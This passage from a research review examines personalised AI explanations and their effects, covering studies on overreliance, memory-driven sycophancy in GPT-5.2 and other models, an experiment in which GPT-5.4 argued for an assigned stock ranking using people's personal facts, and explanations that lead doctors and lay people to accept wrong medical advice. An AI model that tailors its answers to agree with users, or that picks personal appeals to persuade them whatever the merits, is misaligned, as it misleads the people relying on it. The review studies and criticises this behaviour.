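Only three of the 32 combinations of characteristic and outcome showed a significant link, when one or two would be expected by chance. Older people did worse in the test, scoring about 1.7 marks lower out of 15 for a 30-year age gap. People with higher openness scores also did slightly worse and trusted the system less. The researchers found the openness results so odd that they suspect their ten-item questionnaire measured openness badly.

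In the same experiment, how well people thought they understood the system had almost no correlation with their test scores (0.014) and a weak correlation with trust (0.20). This matters more than the previous result for anyone who designs explanations by asking people about them.

Nimmo and colleagues conclude that ordinary users may be more alike than different, and they question whether personalising explanations is worthwhile. But everyone in their study saw the same kind of explanation, so they didn't test personalised ones. Two groups can do equally well with one explanation even if each would do better with a different one. Older people understood less, but a designer can't tell from that result what to change. The study also provides little evidence about experts, because nobody rated their own experience with AI above 6 out of 10.

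### Hints for students who don't read explanations

Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, tailored explanations to a type of person. They used a tutoring program that teaches students an algorithm for solving puzzles with constraints. The program gives hints, and students can click a button to see why they got a particular hint. The full explanation has six pages.

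Earlier research with this program had found that students with a low need for cognition, who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, paid less attention to the explanations. Less conscientious students had also learned more when explanations were available, while more conscientious ones had learned less. Bahel and colleagues therefore recruited students who scored low on both traits and tried to get them to read more of the explanations.

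In the new version, the first page of the explanation opened automatically beside the hint. If a student tried to close it within 27 seconds, a message encouraged her to keep reading. The content of the explanations did not change.

| | Original version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 16 | 20 |
| Read beyond the first page | 3 | 14 |
| Time looking at explanations, per hint | 6.6 seconds | 34.1 seconds |
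| Learning gain | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The learning gain is the improvement between two tests, divided by the largest improvement the student could have made. A gain of 0.7 is excellent, and the groups differ by nearly three standard deviations. Effects this large are rare in education, so a result from 36 students needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

It also isn't clear that reading the explanations caused the learning. Across both groups, students who looked at them for longer tended to learn more (a correlation of 0.5). But the group using the new version both looked for longer and learned more, so the correlation would appear even if something else about that version helped. Of the students using the original version, the two who spent by far the longest on the later pages learned very little.

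The automatic opening probably had more effect than the message, since seven of the ten students who saw the message dismissed it. Students with the new version said they understood the hints better, but they tended to find the explanations more distracting and confusing. These differences in ratings weren't significant.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

These studies differ in trait, task and outcome. Nimmo and colleagues didn't measure need for cognition, though they mention it as a more promising trait than the ones they chose. Their explanations took seconds to read, so a reluctant reader had less to skip. They tested whether people understood the AI system, while the tutoring researchers tested whether students had learned the subject.

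None of this is needed to explain the disagreement, however, because the two studies tested different things and their findings could both be right. One tested whether different people respond differently to the same explanation, and the other tested whether people of one type do better when an explanation is harder to ignore.

Neither study shows that an explanation should depend on personality. Bahel and colleagues had no comparison group of students with high scores, so opening the explanation automatically might have helped everyone, in which case the program should do so for all students. The earlier finding that conscientious students learned less with explanations is a reason to doubt that it helps everyone, but a proper test would give both versions to both types of student.

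Some evidence supports fitting explanations to broader groups. Bahel and colleagues describe a study of a simulated system for managing a speech impairment, in which patients preferred less detailed explanations than clinicians did. Nimmo and colleagues similarly recommend understanding the needs of groups such as data scientists, specialists and regulators before trying to fit explanations to individual personalities. Designers can also judge what someone needs to know more easily from their job than from a score for openness.

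### Adjusting help to how people use it

An assistant could instead track what people do with its advice. *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) tried this with logic puzzles in which people had 20 minutes to choose medicines for as many imaginary aliens as they could. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

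In the first experiment, with 147 people, the researchers included "probe" questions on which they deliberately made the AI's answer wrong. After two of these, they could predict with 92% accuracy whether someone belonged to the half of participants who overrelied more on the AI. Adding personality, response times or how often the person followed the AI in general didn't improve the prediction.

The link between personality and overreliance was inconsistent, which is a further reason to fit explanations to behaviour instead. People who overrelied had a significantly lower need for cognition in the first experiment, but not in the second, which had 526 participants. Overreliance seems fairly stable within a session. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) had found that people who overrelied in the first half of a study continued to do worse in the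 second half.

In the second experiment, the system classified each person after two probe questions and then chose how to help. People who overrelied on the AI saw its recommendation at once when it was certain and got no recommendation when it was uncertain. The others saw the recommendation at once, except on easy questions where the AI was certain, which they had to answer first.

The researchers compared this with three alternatives: giving each person the treatment designed for the other group, always showing the recommendation first, and randomly choosing whether to show it first, show it after an initial answer, or not show it. In this table, accuracy is the person's average score minus the AI's, in percentage points.

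| Help given | Overreliers: accuracy | Overreliers: seconds per question | Others: accuracy | Others: seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the person | +3 | 32.5 | +5 | 50.6 |
| Fitted to the other group | −3 | 37.5 | +8 | 39.8 |
| Recommendation always first | −3 | 31.0 | +9 | 43.5 |
| Random | −10 | 39.1 | +9 | 48.6 |

For people who overrelied, the fitted help significantly improved accuracy over every alternative. Accuracy didn't differ significantly for everyone else, and the gain across all participants wasn't significant either. In this experiment, the careful group took about 11 seconds longer per question with their fitted help than with the other group's treatment, a significant difference, although the paper's introduction describes fitted help as making people faster or at least no slower.

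The table also suggests that fitting the help to the person wasn't what made it work. Overreliers did best with the treatment chosen for them, which hid the recommendation when the AI was uncertain. The careful group scored 8 points above the AI with that treatment too, and answered faster than with their own. If everyone had received it, the average would have been about 6 points above the AI at 36 or 37 seconds per question, compared with 4 points and 42 seconds for the fitted help. The difference in accuracy may be due to chance, but the table shows no sign that the careful group needed a different treatment.

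Hiding uncertain recommendations worked so well partly because Swaroop and colleagues had defined the AI as uncertain exactly when it was wrong. An assistant that could always detect its own errors could decline to answer, without anyone having to classify users. Real assistants estimate their own reliability much less accurately. The adaptive explanations that Ibrahim and colleagues describe are more realistic. They explain alternative answers when the AI's confidence is low and only the top answer when it is high, so they adapt to doubts about the answer rather than to the user's habits.

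Fitting the help to careful people may also have made them less careful. In the second half of the session, the careful group accepted 41% of wrong recommendations when the help was fitted to them and 18% when the type of help was random. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people who saw a mix of designs for longer learned to check the AI's recommendations, while those who soon began to see most recommendations immediately developed various habits, including accepting them unchecked. An assistant that removed safeguards for users who had caught its early mistakes could have the same effect.

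Probe questions would be awkward for an assistant because the company would have to give people wrong answers on purpose. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, instead adapted help to people's trust in the AI, and reduced overreliance by inserting forced pauses. That avoids lying to users, but the company still needs a way to tell how much someone trusts the assistant.

### The same advice with a personal argument

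The closest parallel to a movie explanation that mentions the viewer's history is an experiment on financial advice. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 US adults with investing experience ranked three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but unnamed, and each came with market data, an argument for investing and an argument against. Participants then discussed their rankings with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, and ranked the companies again.

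The researchers gave the AI one of the six possible rankings in advance, regardless of what the participant thought or needed. The AI presented this ranking as its own judgement and argued for it in the same six stages with everyone. For half the participants, the researchers also gave the AI facts such as their age, occupation, income, household and values, and told it to connect every reply to at least one fact about their life. The AI could use only the figures and arguments about the companies that participants could already see.

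| | Without personal facts | With personal facts |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Average movement towards the AI's ranking (at most 4) | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Felt influenced by the AI (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |
| Thought the AI's ranking was right (1 to 7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| Trust in the AI's performance (0 to 7) | 5.25 | 5.41 |
| Liked the AI (1 to 5) | 4.19 | 4.00 |

The first three differences are significant and the others are not. People changed their minds more often when the arguments referred to their lives, and they noticed that the AI had influenced them, but they didn't rate the AI as more trustworthy or its ranking as more correct.

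This result is compatible with the movie experiment by Feng and colleagues, although references to viewing history there raised a score that included trust. That effect was about a third of a standard deviation, and Rahman and colleagues had too few participants to rule out an effect of that size on trust. People also rated the AI's performance fairly highly without the personal arguments, so there was less room for improvement.

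The effect on decisions was also limited, since personal arguments didn't significantly change how likely people said they were to invest in each company or how confident they were in their ranking. Someone can swap two companies she considers nearly equal without changing her mind very much. Even when the AI used neither personal facts nor a matching style, it persuaded 26.7% of people to change their ranking.

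Matching the AI's style to the participant's personality, such as using exclamation marks and emojis with extraverts, had less effect. The share of people who changed their ranking rose from 40.8% to 53.3%, but this wasn't significant after correcting for the number of tests. The effects on how far people moved towards the AI's ranking were even smaller. The content of a personal argument therefore seems to matter more than its tone, at least in a conversation of ten minutes or less.

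Other research on personalised persuasion is mixed, according to the review by Rahman and colleagues. In short debates, an AI with access to people's personal details changed their opinions more often than human opponents did. But political messages that an AI wrote for particular types of people worked no better than general ones, and larger studies of conversations found that facts and evidence mattered more than personalisation. The stock experiment may have produced a larger effect because the options were closely matched and it is sensible to consider personal circumstances when investing.

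### When a suitable reason is not evidence

In the stock experiment, none of the three companies was the right choice for everyone, so nobody accepted a wrong answer. The experiment still shows how a reason can persuade someone without giving her any evidence of whether the advice is good.

In a hypothetical case, the participant is a nurse. If the AI's assigned ranking puts a company with well-established drugs first, it can tell her that she has seen hospitals keep buying the same reliable medicines. If the ranking puts a company with promising research first, it can tell her that she has seen how much difference a new treatment makes. Both remarks are true and draw on her own experience. But the AI would have made whichever one suited its ranking, so hearing it should not make her think the ranking is better.

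Probability theory makes the point more exactly. When someone hears a reason for an answer, she should update the odds that the answer is right in this way:

new odds = old odds × (chance of hearing such a reason if the answer is right ÷ chance of hearing it if the answer is wrong)

Suppose a user thinks an assistant's answer to a factual question is 80% likely to be right, or odds of 4 to 1. If the assistant can find a reason that suits her for any answer, she is equally likely to get one whether the answer is right or wrong, so the odds should stay at 4 to 1. If she instead assumes that right answers are twice as likely as wrong ones to come with such a reason, the odds rise to 8 to 1, and she becomes 89% sure without having learned anything relevant.

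The same problem affects any assistant that can argue for both sides, as ChatGPT did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. A personal reason may be even more convincing, because the nurse knows the part about her is true.

Other personal facts do bear on the answer. If the nurse will need her money in three years, she should probably avoid a risky company. A useful test is whether the recommendation would change if the fact were different. In the stock experiment, the recommendation would not have changed, because the researchers had chosen the ranking beforehand, yet the AI gave people's circumstances as reasons for it.

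Rahman and colleagues also found that people who disagreed most with the AI at the start moved furthest towards its ranking, partly because they had further to move, but were less likely to think it was right. Less experienced investors felt more influenced by the conversation and gained more confidence from it. They also changed their rankings more often (52.0% against 38.6%), but that difference wasn't significant after correction. If the difference is real, personal arguments would most affect the people least able to judge them.

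### Memory can change the answer itself

The personal facts in the stock experiment affected only the argument, but in an assistant that remembers its user, they can also affect the answer. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that when a model has memory, the opinion it agrees with may come from an earlier conversation instead of the current question.

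Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested this with simulated conversations in which a user expressed either a plausible misconception about science or medicine or a principle that would justify an immoral act. They then asked a model a related question with a known answer. In some tests the model had no information about the user, in others it had the whole earlier conversation, and in others it had short notes about that conversation from one of three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS and Zep).

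These results are for GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. "Switched" is the share of questions that the model had answered correctly with no information about the user, but on which it now chose the answer that fitted the user's mistaken belief.

| What the model had | Science: correct | Science: switched | Moral: correct | Moral: switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 87.9% | 1.3% | 94.8% | 1.0% |
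| Whole earlier conversation | 87.9% | 1.1% | 89.7% | 5.7% |
| Mem0 notes | 85.7% | 3.5% | 55.7% | 41.2% |
| MemOS notes | 86.3% | 2.6% | 62.3% | 34.3% |
| Zep notes | 85.7% | 3.7% | 78.6% | 18.1% |

The model hardly ever switches when it has no information about the user, so the small figures in the first row are just variation between runs. Memory did little harm on science questions. On moral questions, where the correct answer was one that most people agreed on, Mem0's notes reduced accuracy almost to the 50% expected from guessing.

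Giving the assistant the whole earlier conversation did much less damage than giving it notes on that conversation. Bensal and colleagues think this is because the memory systems condense what the user said and drop the context that corrected it. A note might record that the user believes something without recording that the assistant had explained why it was wrong. Pushback from the assistant in the earlier conversation made almost no difference with Mem0 but reduced switching with Zep. When the user admitted the mistake, switching on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9% with Mem0.

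Memory also helped when the user's beliefs were correct. With those beliefs in its notes, the model corrected 38% to 43% of its initially wrong answers to science questions and 72% to 87% of those to moral questions.

Combining these rates with GPT-5.2's accuracy gives a rough estimate of when Mem0's notes would make the model more accurate overall. Correct beliefs would raise accuracy by about 5 percentage points in science and 4 in moral questions, while mistaken ones would lower it by about 2 and 39 points respectively. For the notes to help overall, users' beliefs would therefore have to be right more than about a third of the time in science and about nine times out of ten in moral questions.

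Even that comparison overstates the benefit of memory, because a user who is already right gains little when the assistant agrees with her. She needs the assistant most when she is wrong, but remembering her opinion makes it less likely to correct her then. An answer that depends on what she already believes is also weaker evidence for that belief, however good the explanation.

The conversations in this test were artificial, and each centred on a single misconception, so the misconception probably stood out more in the notes than it would among months of ordinary chats.

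### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversations instead. They had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks and collected about 90 questions from each. They then asked five models for personal advice, with and without information from those conversations, and had another model judge whether the advice was too agreeable.

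A short profile of the user increased agreeable responses by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1. Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable when given the user's actual conversations, but also 15% more agreeable when given artificial conversations that had nothing to do with the user. So part of the effect may come from having any long conversation in its context.

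GPT-5.1 was the newest of the five models, so developers may have reduced the problem. But the later GPT-5.2 still switched often on moral questions in the experiment by Bensal and colleagues. The tests were quite different, and a model that no longer flatters people about their behaviour may still give too much weight to a principle in its notes.

Jain and colleagues also had participants rate political explanations from two of the models. The explanations reflected a participant's views more closely only when the model had correctly inferred those views, and the increase was a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred participants' politics reasonably accurately in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 45%. In the movie experiment, the problem was that the system might read too much into viewing history and infer tastes people didn't have, whereas here a correct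 inference made the explanation more one-sided.

### From agreeable answers to accepted errors

These memory experiments measured what models wrote, and the stock experiment measured what people did when there was no wrong answer. No study here tested whether an assistant that remembers people leads them to accept more wrong answers. Memory could do so by making the assistant wrong more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing.

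For example, GPT-5.2 answered 12.1% of the science questions wrongly with no information about the user and 14.3% wrongly when given Mem0's notes on a user's misconception. If people accepted 60% of the wrong answers in both cases, they would accept about 7 wrong answers per 100 questions without the notes and 9 with them. If a personal explanation also raised the acceptance rate to 70%, they would accept about 10. These acceptance rates are invented, but both effects are plausible, and someone who already holds the mistaken belief would have less reason to check the answer.

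An agreeable assistant may also change what people ask. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) analysed 95,000 messages from 1,015 people in a long-running study. People who had used sycophantic or biased models asked the AI more often to make judgements and decisions for them on personal matters. A separate group of 52 people who donated their chat records underestimated how often they did this, and many were unhappy when they saw the results. The questions usually had no single right answer, so the researchers didn't count errors.

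### Where the personal facts came from

People in the stock experiment had filled in a questionnaire about themselves, and viewers in the movie experiment had ticked the films they had seen, so both groups had little reason to be surprised when the system used this information. An assistant with access to a user's messages, purchases and contacts could easily mention something the user hadn't expected it to use.

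In *When Recommender Systems Snoop into Social Media, Users Trust Them Less for Health Advice*, Sun, Drivas and colleagues (2023) studied 341 people who received fitness plan recommendations from a system, and varied the stated basis for the recommendation. People trusted the system less when told that it drew on their friends' social media activity, and they preferred recommendations based on their own preferences.

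The system's explanation was personal and easy to understand, but it drew attention to something people disliked. A company could avoid the loss of trust by leaving out where its information came from, but this would make the explanation less honest, even if more popular. It would be better to let people choose which information the system uses. Sun and colleagues found that this choice increased trust.

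### Developers' rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should adapt to users. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI required that the facts in an answer to an objective question stay the same however the user phrases the question. If the user gives an opinion, the model may acknowledge why the user might hold it, but shouldn't change its position just to agree. OpenAI also told its models not to steer users, through selective emphasis or other means, in pursuit of the models' own agenda.

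The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude allows Claude to choose what to emphasise and to present things compassionately, as long as this doesn't mislead people. Claude may appeal to someone's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. By that standard, Claude may mention that the nurse needs her money in three years if this affects which investment suits her, but it may not appeal to her experience of hospitals if it would have done so whatever the ranking.

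Both sets of rules therefore allow a model to adapt its explanations to the user, but not to change the facts to please her. The difficult cases are those in which every statement is true but the model has selected the ones most likely to persuade her. Rahman and colleagues produced such a case with written instructions alone. In all 240 conversations, GPT-5.4 argued for the ranking they had assigned to it, and participants learned only after the experiment that the ranking wasn't the AI's own judgement.

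## Health advice and other answers where errors are costly

A personalised explanation can persuade people whether or not the advice is good, and how much harm this does depends on what they are deciding. Someone who accepts a wrong answer about mixing medicines could end up in hospital, whereas accepting a wrong answer about Brazil's population does very little harm.

### How bad an error can be before an explanation stops paying

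Whether an explanation is worth having depends partly on three quantities:

- p is the chance that the answer is right.
- B is the benefit of accepting a right answer instead of rejecting it.
- L is the loss from accepting a wrong answer instead of rejecting it.

Suppose an explanation raises the share of right answers that people accept by Δa and the share of wrong answers by Δb. Each answer then brings an average extra benefit of p × Δa × B and an average extra loss of (1 − p) × Δb × L. The explanation pays if the benefit is larger than the loss, which means:

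L/B < (p × Δa) ÷ ((1 − p) × Δb)

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding an explanation to an answer without sources raised acceptance by 11.0 points when the answer was right and 4.6 points when it was wrong. When the answer already had sources, the increases were 6.5 and 8.7 points, respectively. The table gives the resulting limits on L/B.

| Answers that are right | Explanation added to a bare answer | Explanation added to sources |
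|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| 99% | 237 | 74 |

If the assistant is right 90% of the time, adding an explanation to a bare answer does more good than harm as long as accepting a wrong answer is less than 21.5 times as harmful as accepting a right one is beneficial. Trivia questions easily meet that condition. But suppose a woman asks whether she can take a painkiller with her blood pressure tablets. A right "yes" spares her a headache, while a wrong one could damage her kidneys. If she considers the damage a thousand times worse than the headache, the assistant would have to be right about 99.8% of the time for the explanation to do more good than harm.

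These limits are only illustrative. They assume that an explanation raises the two acceptance rates by the same amounts however accurate the assistant is, although people who already accept nearly everything have little room to accept more. They also assume that all right answers are equally useful, all wrong ones are equally harmful, and reading takes no time. The 4.6-point rise has a margin of error of about six points, so the limits for bare answers could be less than half as high, or there could be no limit.

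If the camera result carried over to AI assistants, it would suggest that explanations make people accept fewer right answers and more wrong ones. An explanation with that effect does harm whatever the stakes.

### Lay people judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested explanations on a medical decision in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They showed 623 people without medical training 12 photos each and asked whether each showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. People judged the photos with and without an AI's prediction, which was right for 10 of the 12.

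Everyone saw the prediction and the AI's confidence in it. Some also saw a heat map of the parts of the photo that mattered most, some saw similar photos, and some read an explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images. There were only two possible answers, so the changes in accuracy are also changes in acceptance, and we can use them directly in the formula.

| Added to the prediction | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Limit on L/B |
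|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | 2.9 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | 3.1 |
| Similar photos | +10.9 | −17.0 | 3.2 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | 3.2 |

The written explanation changed people's decisions most, but the limit is about 3 for all four designs. People lost about 1.6 points of accuracy when the AI was wrong for every point they gained when it was right. The explanations made people follow the AI more but didn't make them much better at knowing when to follow it.

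Because the AI was usually right, the written explanation still produced the largest average gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone. The designs did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but when the AI was wrong, the extra harm from the written explanation was statistically significant (p = 0.035).

The average gain in accuracy is a poor summary here because missing a cancer, which may then spread before the person sees a doctor, is much worse than wasting an appointment on a harmless mole. Across all four designs, AI help improved accuracy by about 11 points for harmless moles and 6 points overall. Half the photos showed melanomas, so accuracy on those must have improved by only about one point.

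A separate program made the predictions, and GPT-4V wrote justifications for them afterwards. In one case, the program mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V supported this by writing that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V seldom invented a symptom. More often it matched a vague feature of the photo to a real sign of cancer, which a person without training can't easily dispute. The researchers' instructions may have led GPT-4V to sound more confident than it otherwise would.

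### Whether doctors resist wrong advice

In a second experiment, 153 primary care doctors diagnosed skin conditions from photos by typing their own answers. The AI's wrong predictions barely affected their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors resisted its mistakes. In Zewe's MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says this is because clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while non-experts use the explanation to form an opinion.

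That is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The task was so hard that the doctors' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so they could rarely have switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one. A doctor who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would have scored the same.

Medical students did the same task, and more of them seemed to defer to the AI. But the researchers counted people as deferring if they were right only when the AI was right. That would include anyone who didn't know the answers to the cases the AI got wrong.

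Other studies have found that wrong advice does mislead doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. Wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants who saw an AI's heat maps and decisions became 13.4 points more accurate when the AI was right and 4.8 points less accurate when it was wrong, with a drop of 9.6 points among students. Training seems to partly protect people from wrong advice.

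### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

A doctor may also check advice against its sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors each answer 16 multiple-choice questions. The doctors first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. CORA is a system built on Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The doctors rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

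Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts are enough to work out what happened when CORA was right and when it was wrong.

| | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors right before seeing its answer | 73% | 52% |
| Doctors right afterwards | 90% | 34% |

Overall, the doctors gained 104 right answers when CORA was right and lost 17 when it was wrong. CORA's help therefore did more good than harm overall, unless the harm of losing a right answer was more than about six times the benefit of gaining one. The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from the doctors thinking about the question twice.

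The doctors were misled much more often when they thought a citation supported CORA's wrong answer. Among doctors who had started out right, 23 of the 25 who thought no citation supported CORA's answer kept their own, compared with only 8 of the 23 who thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the doctors rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those already partly convinced by it might have judged its sources more generously.

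The doctors still had good reason to give weight to the citations. On questions that three doctors rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought at least one citation supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. Because apparent support was a useful sign on average, the doctors also accepted so many of the wrong answers that had it. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease and drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question. A layperson would find its absence even harder to notice.

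### Radiologists who benefited from seeing the steps

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found a more encouraging result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone, and the others had help from GPT-4, which gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

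Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who got a diagnosis with little or no explanation. When GPT-4 was wrong, those who read the reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis 30% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw little or no explanation. The reasoning therefore improved accuracy without clearly increasing how often radiologists accepted errors, perhaps because they could compare each step with the scan.

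Part of the benefit may have come from better diagnoses rather than better explanations. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its steps and 75% when it didn't. That difference is only one case in 20, but it could account for up to five points of the 7.2-point advantage. Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage after adjusting for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, but it was not significant when they kept only cases where the model did equally well in every format.

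The ranked list did badly, with radiologists giving its first diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time when that diagnosis was wrong. This is surprising, since a list of alternatives should remind a doctor that the first one may be wrong. However, the groups saw different wrong diagnoses, and each format had only four to seven wrong cases, so a few tempting ones could have had a large effect.

### Warning people before they ask

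Another approach is to warn people about the assistant's weaknesses in advance, so that they are more careful with all its answers. A warning that makes people accept fewer answers of both kinds has the opposite effect to an explanation, so by the formula it is worthwhile when L/B is above the limit.

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested such warnings on 500 US adults. A baseline group of 116 saw only the usual line that AI can make mistakes. The other 384 first read a series of cards about the risks of language models, each with an example of a bad answer to a health question. The cards described either general risks or risks specific to health. Two of the four card conditions also explained how language models work, for example that they generate text by probability and often can't trace where a claim came from.

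Everyone then read the same five health conversations with a chatbot and answered questions about trust. On a five-point scale, trust in language models for health information averaged 3.13 in the baseline group and 2.73 among people who had read the cards, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks.

The explanation of how the models work had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.071), though the estimate was a small further reduction. It also didn't make people more confident about when to rely on a model. People with the cards knew more about what could go wrong, but this didn't give them a way to spot it in a particular answer.

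People also rated how comfortable they would be using a language model and an ordinary web search for five kinds of task. The table shows how much the cards reduced their preference for the model over the search.

| Task | Reduction (standard deviations) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Help with an impairment or condition | 0.30 | 0.008 |
| Medical questions | 0.29 | 0.006 |
| Therapeutic support | 0.25 | 0.055 |
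| Healthy living | 0.11 | 0.441 |
| Emotional companionship | 0.07 | 0.596 |

Companionship was the only task for which people preferred the model in every condition. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people value the model because it responds immediately and doesn't judge them, and that warnings about accuracy don't change this. Such warnings may be least effective for a lonely user whose assistant remembers details of her life.

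The experiment measured attitudes, so it doesn't show whether the warned group would have rejected more wrong answers in particular or more answers overall. The baseline group read no cards, so some of the fall in trust may have come from spending several minutes reading about failures. Participants' comments suggest they took away a general caution. One wrote that "we can and should verify all important information before acting", but few mentioned what they would check or how. Another dismissed the bad examples as unlike the answers from the version of ChatGPT they paid for.

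Warnings may be most useful for people who know least about AI. In the baseline group, people who did worst on a two-question test about language models trusted the models most and felt surest about when to rely on them. The cards lowered trust most among people with low scores, but only people who did well on the test became more confident in their decisions.

### Finding out that the advice was wrong

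A film viewer knows within two hours whether a recommendation was good. She never learns about the good films she rejected, but she can soon tell whether a service understands her taste, and a bad film wastes only an evening. Someone who follows advice about a diet or a pension may wait years for the result, and even then may not know whether the advice caused it, just as someone who recovers from a cold may have followed useless advice.

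Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this feedback matters. In each of four experiments, people answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor and answered those again. In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. The first four conversations gave the advisor a record of good or bad advice, and the fifth tested how much people still relied on it.

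In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the assistant persuaded 95% of students if it had been right on all four earlier questions, 80% if it had been right on two and 61% if it had been wrong on all four. In the second experiment, 128 students got no feedback, and the rates were 90%, 88% and 89%, so the assistant's earlier errors made almost no difference.

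People in the second experiment rated the assistant that was always wrong as making more mistakes than the one that was always right, but they followed it just as often. A survey of their opinions would therefore have overstated how careful they were.

These students had been very unsure of their original answer to the fifth question, so changing it was often sensible. The assistant had a harder task in the third experiment, where the fifth question was the one each person had answered correctly with the most confidence. Jones and colleagues randomly decided who got feedback. The assistant then argued for the wrong answer, and the table shows how many people it persuaded in conversation.

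| | Right four times before | Wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people became much warier of an assistant with a bad record than of one with a better record. Without feedback, the difference was not significant and was in the opposite direction.

Feedback also had a downside, because every figure in this table is a share of people who gave up a right answer. After seeing the assistant proved right four times, 67% of people gave up a right answer on its advice, compared with 38% of those who never learned how it had done. With about 50 people in each group, that difference is unlikely to be chance. People can learn from feedback how often an assistant is right, which is p in the formula, but not which answer is wrong. If a health assistant is right 99 times in 100, a user with perfect feedback would still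 have good reason to trust the one wrong answer.

The assistant's arguments mattered as well as its record. In the same experiment, some people got only the assistant's answer, with no reasons. After four right answers with feedback, this persuaded 25% of them, compared with 67% of those who had a conversation. In the fourth experiment, where everyone got feedback, GPT-5 persuaded people more often than human advisors did (83% against 65%), and a good record helped GPT-5 much more than it helped the humans.

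The assistant in these experiments made its case deliberately, and an ordinary assistant that makes a mistake may argue less cleverly. Most participants in the first three experiments were also psychology students with nothing at stake. People can sometimes tell on their own that an assistant is wrong. In the third experiment, even without feedback, the assistant was less persuasive during the first four conversations when it argued for false answers (48%) than for true ones (81%). But people had felt sure about those questions, and patients often ask about a disease because they know nothing about it.

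### Whether high stakes make people careful

All this would matter less if people checked carefully whenever a mistake would be serious. The cost-benefit account of checking predicts that they will, because a larger loss justifies more effort, and the maze experiment with a larger bonus supports that prediction.

In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) tested the prediction on an invented medical task. The 52 participants looked at images of creatures made of blocks and decided whether each had a bone disease, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. For about half of them, the disease was mild and the bonus was £1.50, while for the rest it was life-threatening and the bonus was £4.50.

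People with more at stake took longer over their decisions but were wrong more often when the AI was wrong. Johnson concludes that the longer they took, the more they deferred to wrong advice, but the published estimates don't quite show this. With low stakes, people who took longer were more likely to keep a right answer against wrong advice. With high stakes, the estimated effect of taking longer was almost exactly zero, so extra time no longer helped but didn't appear to do harm.

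The experiment may not have changed the stakes as intended. On average, both groups rated the task's importance at the top of the scale. The larger bonus also required 90% accuracy for full payment, compared with 75% for the smaller one, so the high-stakes group may have followed the AI because they doubted they could reach 90% alone.

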